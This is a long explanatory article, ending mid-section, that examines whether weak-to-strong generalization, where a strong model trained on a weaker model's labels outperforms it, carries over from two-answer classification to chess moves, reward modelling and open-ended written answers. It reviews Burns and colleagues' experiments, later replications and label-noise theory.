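# Does weak-to-strong generalization extend beyond binary classification to open-ended language tasks?

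## What is weak-to-strong generalization, and what counts as an open-ended task?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable AI model trained on a less capable model's answers to become more accurate than the less capable model. This is a little surprising, because the capable model also trains on the other model's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and devised the experiment that later work has mostly repeated. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with two possible answers, but the models that people most want to supervise write code, proofs and advice. Whether the effect extends to these tasks is a separate question.

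Developers shape chat assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and training makes highly rated responses more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good responses from bad ones, and the research is motivated by the worry that they won't always be able to. Burns and colleagues ask what happens when a model writes a million lines of complicated code and nobody can confidently tell whether it does what the user asked or is safe to run. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, imagine entire software stacks, in several programming languages, that no engineer could review in full.

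A milder version of this problem already exists. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of code changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The reviewers were short of time, but presumably most of them could have judged the code if they'd had enough of it. Weak-to-strong experiments are meant to mimic the harder case, where the supervisor isn't able to judge the work.

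That case is hard to study directly because checking whether the training worked requires correct answers, which nobody has. Burns and colleagues therefore used an analogous setup in which a small model stands in for the human, a large model stands in for the superhuman one, and the experimenters hold back correct answers for marking. OpenAI's public announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), describes humans as "weak supervisors" of future systems, and the small model in these experiments is likewise called the weak supervisor. The large model that learns from it is the strong student, and each output the student trains on is a weak label.

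### The three training runs

In pretraining, a language model is trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and learns a great deal about the world in the process. Fine-tuning is a much shorter second stage, in which the model trains on examples of one task.

Take a task from SciQ, a set of 13,679 science exam questions that Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, assembled with the help of crowd workers. One question reads "What is the least dangerous radioactive decay?" and offers alpha, beta, gamma and zeta decay. The correct option is alpha. (Zeta decay does not exist.) To turn such an item into a task with two answers, Burns and colleagues paired the question with a single option and asked for a verdict on the pair: correct or incorrect. They kept as many correct pairs as incorrect ones, so that blind guessing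 scores 50%. The experiment then has three runs:

1. The experimenters fine-tune the small model on correct labels for half of the questions. It then judges the other half, and those judgements, errors included, become the weak labels.
2. They fine-tune the large model on the weak labels. This strong student sees no correct labels in its fine-tuning.
3. They take a fresh copy of the large model and fine-tune it on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when the supervision is good.

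All three models then sit the same test, which the experimenters mark against the correct answers.

A weak label can take the form of a bare verdict, "correct", which is a hard label. It can also carry the supervisor's degree of confidence, say a 70% probability that "alpha decay" is correct, which is a soft label. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their two-answer language tasks. If $q$ is the supervisor's probability for "correct" and $p$ is the student's, the ordinary training loss on that item is

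$$L = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

and it reaches its minimum when $p = q$. A student that drove the loss as low as it can go would therefore reproduce the supervisor's probabilities, wrong ones included. Training the student on all the weak labels with this loss and nothing else is called naive fine-tuning, and on paper it aims at a copy of the supervisor.

### Performance gap recovered

The standard score for these experiments compares the three test results:

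$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling model that the student closes. If the supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has closed 10 of the 20 points, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling model.

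Nothing confines the score to that range. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) includes a text classification test on data unlike the training data, in which the weak supervisor scored 66.3% and the ceiling model 70.8%. One method that pools three weak supervisors left the student at 64.4%, below the supervisor, for a PGR of −0.43. (A loss of two points looks dramatic there because the gap was only four and a half points wide, one of several weaknesses of PGR.)

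### Elicitation and imitation

The usual explanation for why a student can do better than its labels is elicitation, meaning that the training brings out knowledge the large model already has and does not need to teach it anything new. Burns and colleagues reason that a model able to write complicated code should also have some internal grasp of whether that code follows the user's instructions. In the decay example, the fact that a sheet of paper stops alpha particles very likely appeared many times in the large model's pretraining data. Weak labels that are right more often than not can show the model which task to do, and it can then use the physics it learned in pretraining.

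If the student's advantage comes from what it learned in pretraining, a student with little pretraining should have no advantage. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They took 154 saved copies of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, from successive points in pretraining. They trained each copy to judge which of two responses was more helpful, or less harmful, using labels from a supervisor model of about one billion parameters. The earliest copies (roughly the first 15 for Pythia) failed to beat the supervisor. Later copies beat it by a margin that grew for a while and then levelled off.

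That is the pattern elicitation predicts, though the experiment's design favours it. Yao and colleagues froze the large model and trained only a linear layer on top, so the student could use no features beyond those learned in pretraining. If the whole model were trained, the student might also learn something new from the labels, for better or worse.

The student may instead learn to imitate its supervisor. The loss rewards agreement with the supervisor, so a student with enough capacity and enough examples could learn to predict the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, naive fine-tuning should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, concludes that weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student not being too good at its own training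 objective. In its researchers' Bayesian interpretation, the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts with a stronger prior for the truth, and a modest amount of training does not overturn it. On this view, the result depends on how long the training runs and on whether the supervisor's errors form a pattern that is easy for the student to learn.

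The stand-in experiment may overstate how well a superhuman student would generalize, for two reasons. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that simple science questions like those in SciQ appear in some form in the pretraining data of the GPT-4 models they used, which would make the knowledge easy to bring out, but a superhuman model's most valuable knowledge may never have appeared in any text. A superhuman model pretrained largely on human writing may also reproduce human errors more easily than today's large models reproduce those of small ones.

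### From two answers to open text

The same piece of science can call for quite different kinds of answer.

| Answer type | A task about radioactive decay | What the weak label contains |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | Is "alpha decay" the correct answer to the SciQ question? | Yes or no, or one probability |
| Many classes | Which of the four options is the least dangerous? | One option, or four probabilities |
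| Several labels at once | Which of the four options are real kinds of decay? | A separate yes or no for each option |
| Structured output | Fill in two slots for alpha decay: particle emitted, barrier that stops it | "Helium nucleus; sheet of paper" |
| Worked solution | A sample halves every 8 days. What fraction is left after 24? | Lines of reasoning that end in "one eighth" |
| Open-ended text | Explain why alpha decay is the least dangerous | A written explanation |

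In the first three rows the student picks from a fixed list. From the fourth row on it writes, and the training changes accordingly. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and fine-tuning on a written answer means raising the probability of each token in turn, given the question and the tokens so far. For a question $x$ and a weak answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

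$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The student usually gets only the supervisor's finished text, which is a hard label many tokens long. In principle, the supervisor could instead pass on its probabilities for every possible token at each step.

Somerstep and colleagues give an example of such a label. They wanted a strong model to answer questions in the voice of a pirate, and had a weaker model, Falcon 7B, write the training answers. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon gave a pirate greeting and named John Wayne, but the actor was Paul Newman. The label has the style the student should learn but also a factual error, and the loss above doesn't distinguish between them. After training on such answers, GPT-3.5 was asked for words that rhyme with "instruct". It promised, in a pirate's voice, to instruct the user, and listed no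 rhymes. Before this training, it had listed several.

Here, an open-ended task is one that has a free-text answer and allows many different acceptable answers. Burns and colleagues also trained models on chess puzzles, where the student reads the moves so far and writes the next one. That task is generative, as they say, but it isn't open-ended, because each puzzle has one best move and marking it takes a single comparison. The request to explain alpha decay is open-ended. One good answer says that the particles cannot get through the outer layer of the skin. Another adds that they do severe damage once somebody inhales or swallows the source, so "least dangerous" is true only of a source outside the body. A third might name the right decay but give a wrong reason for it, and neither "correct" nor "incorrect" describes that answer well.

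A task's subject matter doesn't show whether it is open-ended either. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built three testbeds for weak-to-strong training, on chat, mathematics and code. In all three, the student chooses between two answers: which response people preferred, whether a mathematical solution is right, or whether a program is right. Success on the code testbed is evidence that weak labels can train a model to judge code, but it leaves open whether they can train a model to write it, even if a good judge would be useful in that training.

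### The question in two parts

When the answer is open-ended text, does a strong student trained on a weak supervisor's output still do better than that supervisor (a PGR above 0)? And how close does it come to what it could do with good supervision (a PGR of 1)?

A student can beat its weak supervisor without improving on its own starting point, and beating the supervisor is sometimes very easy. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports average scores on five sets of multiple-choice questions, including SciQ. The weak supervisor, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 52.6%. The strong model, a Qwen3 with 14 billion, scored 79.4% before training on any weak labels. This score is the untuned strong baseline, and a student could fall 20 points below it in training and still beat the supervisor. Naive fine-tuning on weak labels instead raised the student's score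 to 86.0%, close to the ceiling of 87.0% that the same model reached with correct labels. But weak training can also make a student worse at something than it was before, as with GPT-3.5 and its missing rhymes, and in that case it would have been better to leave the model untuned.

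## What did the original experiments test, and what do they establish?

Burns and colleagues tested three kinds of task: language questions with two possible answers, chess puzzles, and comparisons between chatbot replies. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. On all three kinds of task, students almost always beat their supervisors. The gain varied widely and was smallest on the comparisons, which are the closest of the three to how developers train assistants.

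### Language questions

The 22 language datasets cover ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects. Some already had two classes, such as a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative. Burns and colleagues converted the rest to two classes.

In another SciQ question, Welbl and colleagues ask what type of organism people commonly use to make cheese and yogurt, and supply four options: mesophilic organisms (microbes that grow best at moderate temperatures), protozoa, gymnosperms and viruses. In the conversion, Burns and colleagues kept only two of the four possible question-option pairs, the correct one and one wrong one.

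The conversion therefore also changes how the questions can be solved. Somebody who has never heard of mesophiles has an even chance on the four-option question if they rule out viruses and gymnosperms (pines and their relatives) and guess between the other two. A student on the converted task sees one option at a time, so it can't use elimination. The weak labels also carry less information. If the wrong option that was kept is protozoa, for example, the labels don't show how the supervisor scored viruses. Burns and colleagues similarly removed a class from ANLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, by merging the last two categories.

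Burns and colleagues also restricted the models' output. A language model normally ends in a layer that gives a probability to every possible next token. They replaced this layer with one with two outputs, so the student in these experiments never generates text.

Naive fine-tuning did well under these conditions. PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and much larger students. It rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The paper is a little inconsistent about the widest gaps between supervisor and student. Its introduction gives a typical PGR of about half for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor, but a later section gives a median of about 25% for the largest student and smallest supervisor. Readers can't check whether the converted exam questions behaved like the datasets that were originally binary, because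 Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names with numbers in their charts for confidentiality.

A side experiment gives some direct support to the elicitation account. It used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations without changing the model. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original strong model and 78% after Burns and colleagues had fine-tuned that model on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. Training the strong model on partly wrong labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from its activations.

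### Chess puzzles

In the chess experiment, the student writes out its answer as a move in standard notation, such as "Qxc1+" (the queen captures on c1 and gives check). Many of the puzzles take several moves to solve, but Burns and colleagues graded only the first move. The weak label was the single move to which the supervisor assigned the highest probability. They trained supervisors on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions and students on another 50,000 with weak labels, then tested both on 5,000 puzzles.

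PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and went above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the pattern on the language tasks. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model before fine-tuning. That model already played reasonable chess because its pretraining data included games by fairly strong players.

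The move from choosing an answer to writing one may not be the cause of this, because the chess experiment differed from the language experiments in several other ways. The students trained on hard labels instead of probabilities, went through the data five times instead of twice, and had no early stopping (halting training when performance on held-out examples stops improving). Each of these differences could plausibly make a student more likely to copy its supervisor.

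Weak supervisors presumably also label easy puzzles better than hard ones, and a related experiment suggests that this matters. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models only on correct solutions to easy puzzles, the models improved on the test as a whole, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as before, or slightly worse.

### Reward modelling

A reward model is the part of reinforcement learning from human feedback that stands in for the human raters. It takes a conversation and a possible reply and produces a score. Developers train it on pairs of replies that people have compared, and then train the assistant to write replies that score highly. If $r(d,c)$ is the score for reply $c$ in conversation $d$, the model's probability that people prefer reply $c_2$ to reply $c_1$ is

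$$p = \sigma\big(r(d,c_2) - r(d,c_1)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. Two equal scores give a probability of 50%.

Burns and colleagues used the private comparison data behind ChatGPT's reward models and measured how often the student picked the reply that people had preferred. They left out the reinforcement learning step, so their experiment doesn't show how an assistant would behave after training against such a reward model. In the conference version of the paper, they mention this as an interesting question to study directly.

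Naive fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and PGR almost never exceeded 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Leike (2024), a co-author of the paper, describes the curves as "basically mostly flat" in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Leike cared much more about this result than about the language tasks, and took it as some evidence that ordinary human feedback won't scale to models more capable than their raters.

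| Task | What the student produces | Weak label | PGR with naive fine-tuning | Most helpful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Probability of "correct" | Probability of "correct" | Often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | One written move | One written move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% at small gaps | Bootstrapping |
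| Reward modelling | A score for each reply | Probability that one reply is better | About 10%, rarely above 20% | Generative fine-tuning |

The number of possible answers can't explain this pattern by itself. Reward modelling has two answers, like the language tasks, yet it went worse than chess at small gaps. Unlike the language tasks, it requires the student to judge free text, whose quality has many aspects. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not naturally represent the comparison that raters are making, which would leave less for weak labels to bring out. But they list the difference between the two results among their open questions.

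### How much the students copied

When Burns and colleagues tested reward modelling with a large gap between the supervisor and the student, the student's accuracy rose at first, then fell well before it had seen all the training data once. The student was getting better at predicting the supervisor, errors included, and worse at the task. Overfitting usually means that a model memorises examples it has seen many times, but that can't explain this result because the student had seen each example at most once.

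The researchers estimated how much PGR was lost by training to the end rather than stopping at the best point. The difference was about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks. Finding the best point requires the correct answers, so the method can't be used in practice, and the researchers call it cheating. On all three kinds of task, students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is only possible if the students reproduced some of their supervisors' mistakes.

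Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although they have more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues take this as a sign that large models have trouble fitting the errors of small ones, at least with limited data. Their experiment on SciQ shows that students' improvement over their supervisors depends heavily on how hard the errors are to imitate. In one version, they built weak supervisors that used only some of the internal features available to the student, which guaranteed that the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The students barely improved on these supervisors. In another version, they flipped correct labels at random until the error rate matched that of the weak supervisors. The students did much better than these labels, because random errors contain no pattern to learn.

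So a supervisor's accuracy alone does not predict how well its student will generalize.

### The three remedies

The confidence loss is an attempt to let the student disagree with its supervisor. As before, let $q$ be the supervisor's probability for "correct" and $p$ the student's. Write $\mathrm{CE}(a,p) = -a\log p - (1-a)\log(1-p)$ for the ordinary loss with target $a$, and let $\hat p$ be the student's own verdict, which is 1 if $p$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The new loss is

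$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(q,p) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat p,p),$$

which equals the ordinary loss with the target $(1-\alpha)q + \alpha\hat p$. The student is now training on a blend of the weak label and its own current verdict.

Suppose the supervisor gives "alpha decay" a 30% chance of being correct and the student gives it 80%. Naive fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 30%. With $\alpha = 0.75$, which Burns and colleagues used for their largest students, and a threshold of one half, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so the student becomes slightly more confident. They raised $\alpha$ gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so that the student could learn the task from the weak labels before its own predictions had much influence on the target.

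This method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But smaller students did slightly worse with the method than without it, and it hurt performance on a few datasets. In their public announcement, Burns and colleagues concede that it still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data. In the text classification test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, students trained with it scored slightly below naively trained ones.

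The method also depends on there being two possible answers. Burns and colleagues adjusted the threshold so that exactly half of each batch of examples counted as "correct". This stops the student from giving the same verdict on everything, and it works because they had balanced the classes in advance. They write that the balancing is "only practically feasible in the low-n classification setting", that is, with few classes. For most datasets it made little difference, so a version without it might be good enough. But a threshold doesn't apply to a written explanation, and it's not obvious what the student's own verdict would be. They also tried a variant that multiplies the two models' probabilities, which they thought might suit generative tasks because it treats each example separately. It beat naive fine-tuning on two language tasks but fell well short of the main method, and they did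 not report testing it on text generation.

Bootstrapping replaces one large step with several small ones: the weak supervisor labels data for a slightly larger model, which labels new data for the next, and so on up to the strong student. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models on chess, with a new set of 50,000 puzzles at each step. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size where it had previously levelled off. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. That makes sense because chess was the only task where PGR fell as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so it had the most to gain from small steps.

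For reward modelling, the most effective remedy was an extra round of training on text. Burns and colleagues took the ChatGPT comparison data, discarded the human preferences, and trained the strong model to predict the text of all the replies, good and bad. The idea is that this training makes the model represent the qualities of replies more clearly, so that weak labels can draw on those representations more easily. It raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. Combined with the "cheating" early stopping, it brought PGR to between 30% and 40%. However, some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned more from them than a truly weak supervisor could have provided.

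This remedy trains the student on free text, but the student still scores replies rather than writing them. It also shows that more training on relevant text can improve a student without better labels, which matters when judging later experiments where the weak labels are themselves text.

Several other standard techniques failed to beat naive fine-tuning, including stronger regularization, updating only a small part of the model, and training it to give the same answer to a rephrased question. Keeping only the labels that the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

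### Replication with open models

In EleutherAI's replication, Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B. The researchers used the original 22 datasets, ran SciQ both with and without its supporting passages, and added two more datasets, for 25 in total. On four of them, all the models were nearly perfect, so there was no gap to recover. PGR was above zero on each of the other 21.

They scored the models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "correct" item above a randomly chosen "incorrect" one, so their PGR values aren't directly comparable with those of Burns and colleagues. Still, the basic effect evidently doesn't depend on using OpenAI's models or on the supervisor and student coming from the same family.

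Improving on the basic method proved much harder. The researchers tried the following changes:

- They let the trained student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the new labels, twice over. The results didn't consistently improve.
- They tried two other loss functions, one that penalizes uncertainty in general and one that trains only on examples the student is unsure about. Neither was convincingly better than the ordinary loss.
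- They trained simple classifiers on the strong model's activations and used them to answer the questions, to discard the 10% of examples where classifier and weak label disagreed most, or to replace the weak labels altogether. All three uses did poorly on many datasets.

The confidence loss came closest to being an exception. It beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.135$ on one test and $p = 0.079$ on another). EleutherAI points out that this roughly matches the original charts, where the confidence loss makes a large difference only when the compute gap between student and supervisor is very wide. EleutherAI's student had about 250 times the compute of its supervisor, by the group's rule of thumb that compute grows with the square of a model's size, while the ratios in the original experiments ran into the millions.

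EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, we can infer little from the failures about harder tasks where more knowledge stays hidden. The group also warns that a student that happens to generalize well must still be checked against a more reliable source of truth than the weak supervisor.

### Were the experiments only about two-answer tasks?

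Later papers often describe this line of research as a study of two-answer tasks. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, write that existing studies "focus on simple tasks like binary classification". That fairly describes most of the work, but the original paper also included chess students that wrote their moves and an additional experiment in which students sorted images into many classes.

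The misunderstanding may come partly from the code that Burns and colleagues published so others could run a version of their experiment. The main part covered only two-answer tasks, the images had separate code, and chess was not mentioned. Much of the later work kept the two-answer format. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses newer, more capable models, but it again turns multiple-choice questions into two-answer ones by drawing one wrong option at random. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) builds on OpenAI's code and gives each model a final layer with two outputs.

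Chess is still very different from open-ended writing because it has a single best move. Burns and colleagues list "generalizing our methods and results to complicated generative tasks" as future work, among the simplifications that should be relaxed.

### Two disanalogies, and why they may matter more for written answers

Burns and colleagues name two differences that may make their setup too optimistic about superhuman models. One is imitation saliency, meaning that a superhuman model might copy human errors more easily than the strong models in the experiments copied the errors of small models. The strong models had no practice at predicting small models comparable to the practice a superhuman model would have at predicting humans, and they were rather bad at it.

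Burns and colleagues tested what happens when the student can easily copy its supervisor. They added a line to every language question giving the supervisor's verdict, either "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", followed by "What do you think?" The student could then read the weak labels directly from the question. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with naive fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, since no real supervisor would print its answer in the question. But it shows that the effect can almost disappear when copying is trivial, and that the confidence loss, the best remedy for the language tasks, does little to prevent this.

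Written labels may bring a student closer to that extreme. A page of explanation reveals its writer's vocabulary, level of knowledge and habits of reasoning, almost none of which can be inferred from a bare "incorrect". Pretraining largely teaches a model to continue a text as its author would, so a student could work out from a few examples what sort of writer it is supposed to be, and then reproduce that writer's limits along with the style. But a supervisor's factual errors may follow little pattern, in which case they would act more like the random errors that students overcame in the SciQ experiment. Burns and colleagues didn't test either possibility on written answers.

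Leike states the same caveat more broadly, arguing that people differ from small models, so the experiments are "reasoning by analogy" and not a proof.

The other difference is pretraining leakage, the likely presence of the test material in the pretraining data. A prompting experiment by Burns and colleagues is consistent with this. On seven of the language tasks, they showed the strong model five solved examples and asked for an answer, without fine-tuning. For the largest models, this often worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct labels, so in those cases the relevant knowledge was already easy to bring out.

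Leakage could inflate results on written tasks even more. Explaining why alpha decay is the least dangerous kind requires a student to select and order several facts, whereas judging whether it is requires recognising only one. Explaining is therefore harder, unless pretraining included many good explanations of the same point, as it probably did for a school physics question. A student that writes a better explanation than its supervisor may therefore be drawing on text by competent people, which would not exist for a proof or a program beyond what anybody has written. The image experiment avoids this problem because its students had never seen a class label in pretraining, and PGR was still roughly 40% to 60%. But those students chose from a fixed list of classes, and the paper has no equivalent experiment with text.

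## Why might the number of possible answers change the outcome?

The original experiments can't isolate the effect of having more possible answers, but simple arithmetic gives some idea of it. Extra options make a weak supervisor's mistakes less harmful if the mistakes are spread across many wrong answers, but not if most of them land on the same one. Written answers bring further problems that the existing theorems mostly don't cover.

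### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose a weak supervisor labels many questions that the student treats alike, and gets 40% of them right. If there are ten options and the errors spread evenly, each wrong option receives about 6.7% of the labels. The right option is still six times as common as any other, so a student that learns the most common label will always be right. With two options, the other 60% of the labels all go to the one wrong option, and the student learns that instead.

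Comparing supervisors at the same 40% accuracy favors the ten-option task, because 40% is four times the chance rate with ten options but below chance with two. It's fairer to hold the supervisor's knowledge fixed. A supervisor that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest scores 40% with ten options and 67% with two. In both cases it picks the right answer 33 percentage points more often than any single wrong answer, but the ratio is six to one with ten options and two to one with two. So extra options still help, though less than the first comparison suggests.

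A formula in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) makes this general. Let $c$ be the number of options, $\varepsilon$ the share of wrong labels, and $m^*_k$ the true probability that option $k$ is correct. If the errors spread evenly, the probability that the label names option $k$ is

$$m_k = \Big(1-\frac{c\,\varepsilon}{c-1}\Big)m^*_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{c-1}.$$

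The options keep their order as long as the factor in front of $m^*_k$ is positive, which requires $\varepsilon$ to be below $(c-1)/c$. That limit is 50% for two options, 75% for four, 90% for ten and 99.9% for 1,000. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, for any $\varepsilon$ below this limit, certain deep networks approach the best possible accuracy with enough data and no special treatment of the wrong labels.

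Real supervisors rarely spread their errors evenly across the wrong answers. If accuracy is still 40% with ten options, but 45% of the labels fall on one attractive wrong answer and the remaining 15% on the other eight, a student that learns the most common label is always wrong. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) tested cases between these extremes by gradually skewing the wrong labels towards particular classes, in some runs the ones most easily confused with the correct class. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the correct one. The number of options therefore matters less than whether any single wrong answer is more common than the right one.

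In those experiments, the examples with wrong labels were chosen at random, but a weak supervisor's errors depend on the question. For example, a supervisor that always picks the most familiar word might get most exam questions right but miss nearly all of those with an obscure answer like "mesophilic organisms". If the student can recognise such questions, it can learn the mistake, even when the supervisor's overall accuracy is high. To prevent this, the errors would have to be scattered within each kind of question that the student can tell apart.

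Reducing exam questions to two answer options may hide this problem. Exam writers try to include a tempting wrong option. If a researcher keeps one of three wrong options at random, as some of the later studies do, two thirds of the questions lose the most tempting one. The full question gives the supervisor more ways to be wrong, but it also always includes the option most likely to attract a shared error.

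Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly which errors a student inherits in a simple mathematical setting. The supervisor and student predict numbers, and the student can represent only some of the possible patterns in the data. Write the supervisor's error as $e = e_{\text{in}} + e_{\text{out}}$, where $e_{\text{in}}$ is the part that the student can represent and $e_{\text{out}}$ the part that it can't. In the main case they study, the average squared errors are

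$$\text{supervisor} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2,$$

where $A$ is the error the student would have even with correct labels. The student filters out $e_{\text{out}}$ and copies $e_{\text{in}}$ in full. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds, and the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This agrees with what Burns and colleagues found on SciQ, where students overcame random errors much better than errors they could reproduce exactly.

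The supervisor's outputs alone are not enough to determine which case applies. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical inputs, supervisors and students, where training on a given supervisor's labels helps the student in one world and harms it in the other. Distinguishing the two worlds requires some correct labels. The result covers only squared error and students whose output depends linearly on the labels, so it is at best a guide to what happens when a language model learns from text.

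### What a written label adds

Errors accumulate as a text gets longer. If a supervisor gets each token right 98% of the time, independently of the others, a 50-token answer has no errors about 36% of the time ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$), and a 200-token answer has none less than 2% of the time. These estimates are too low for open-ended writing, where many tokens have acceptable substitutes and a writer can recover from a slip. They are more realistic for a calculation or a program, where one wrong symbol can make everything after it wrong.

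Most of the labels in this example contain an error, yet 98% of their tokens are right. Whether the error rate per label or per token matters more depends on how the student learns. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) likens fine-tuning on text to classification, because each context has a single target token. On that view, a written answer is a series of multi-class tasks (tasks with one correct answer out of more than two fixed options), each with a very long list of options, which should help the student.

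But the wrong tokens in a written answer are far from evenly spread. A weak model that gets a film's star wrong will name another famous actor, not write a random word. An early error also affects what follows. If the label wrongly names John Wayne, the next sentence may discuss his other westerns, and every token in it can look right on its own because it sensibly continues the mistake.

A written label carries its writer's style, length and reasoning as well as the verdict. Suppose a weak supervisor writes that alpha decay is the least dangerous kind because alpha particles are the lightest. The verdict is correct, but the reason is false, since an alpha particle is thousands of times heavier than the electron that beta decay usually emits. If the task had only two possible answers, the label would be "correct" and the student would never see the false reason. When the label is a written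 answer, the false reason becomes part of the training target. The student also learns to stop where the supervisor stopped, possibly before adding that an alpha source is dangerous if swallowed.

On the other hand, the words "alpha decay" take up only a few tokens of a 50-token explanation, so most of the loss comes from the wording rather than the conclusion. A student could learn the format quickly and keep its own knowledge of physics, especially if training is short. Experiments would have to show how far students do this.

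### Confidence in a class and confidence in a sentence

The confidence loss, which blends the weak label with the student's own prediction, is easy to define when the student chooses from a list. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes it using the class to which the student currently assigns the highest probability, so the same formula works for any number of classes.

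For a written answer, the student's verdict could be the whole text it would write. The probability of that text can be low even when the student is confident of the fact, because it also depends on the wording. If the student gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the complete answer has a probability of about 0.5%, even if nearly every alternative it might write also names alpha decay. A threshold on that probability would mostly measure how many ways there are to phrase the answer. Two sentences also can't be averaged the way two probabilities can, so training partly on the weak answer and partly on the student's own would teach the student to give sometimes one and sometimes the other.

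The alternative is to apply the loss at each token. Suppose the weak label reads "because its particles are the lightest" and the student confidently expects "heaviest" as the last word. The confidence loss would let the student keep predicting "heaviest" at that position. At the next position, however, the preceding text still contains "lightest", because training uses the supervisor's words regardless of what the student predicted. The student then has to predict the rest of an argument that it would not have made. A token-level confidence loss can therefore preserve the student's predictions for single words, but it has no obvious way to replace the supervisor's line of reasoning.

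Even the weak label is harder to define at this level. To pass on the supervisor's uncertainty, the experimenters need a probability for each token, but models from different families often divide words differently. Cui and colleagues use whole words as a bridge:

1. They multiply the supervisor's probabilities for the pieces of a word. If "helium" has two pieces with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the word gets 0.72.
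2. They divide that probability among the pieces that the student uses, giving less to pieces where the student is less confident. If its confidence is 0.9 on one piece and 0.6 on the other, their rule gives about 0.87 and 0.83, which again multiply to 0.72.
3. They fill in the probabilities of all the other tokens by rescaling the student's own predictions.

The third step means that the "weak" label consists partly of the student's own predictions. With so many possible tokens, the method's penalty on confident wrong predictions also became so large that it had to be scaled down and extreme values capped. Another added training stage compares whole answers, on the grounds that text generation often benefits from objectives that treat the sequence as a unit.

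### A supervisor close to guessing

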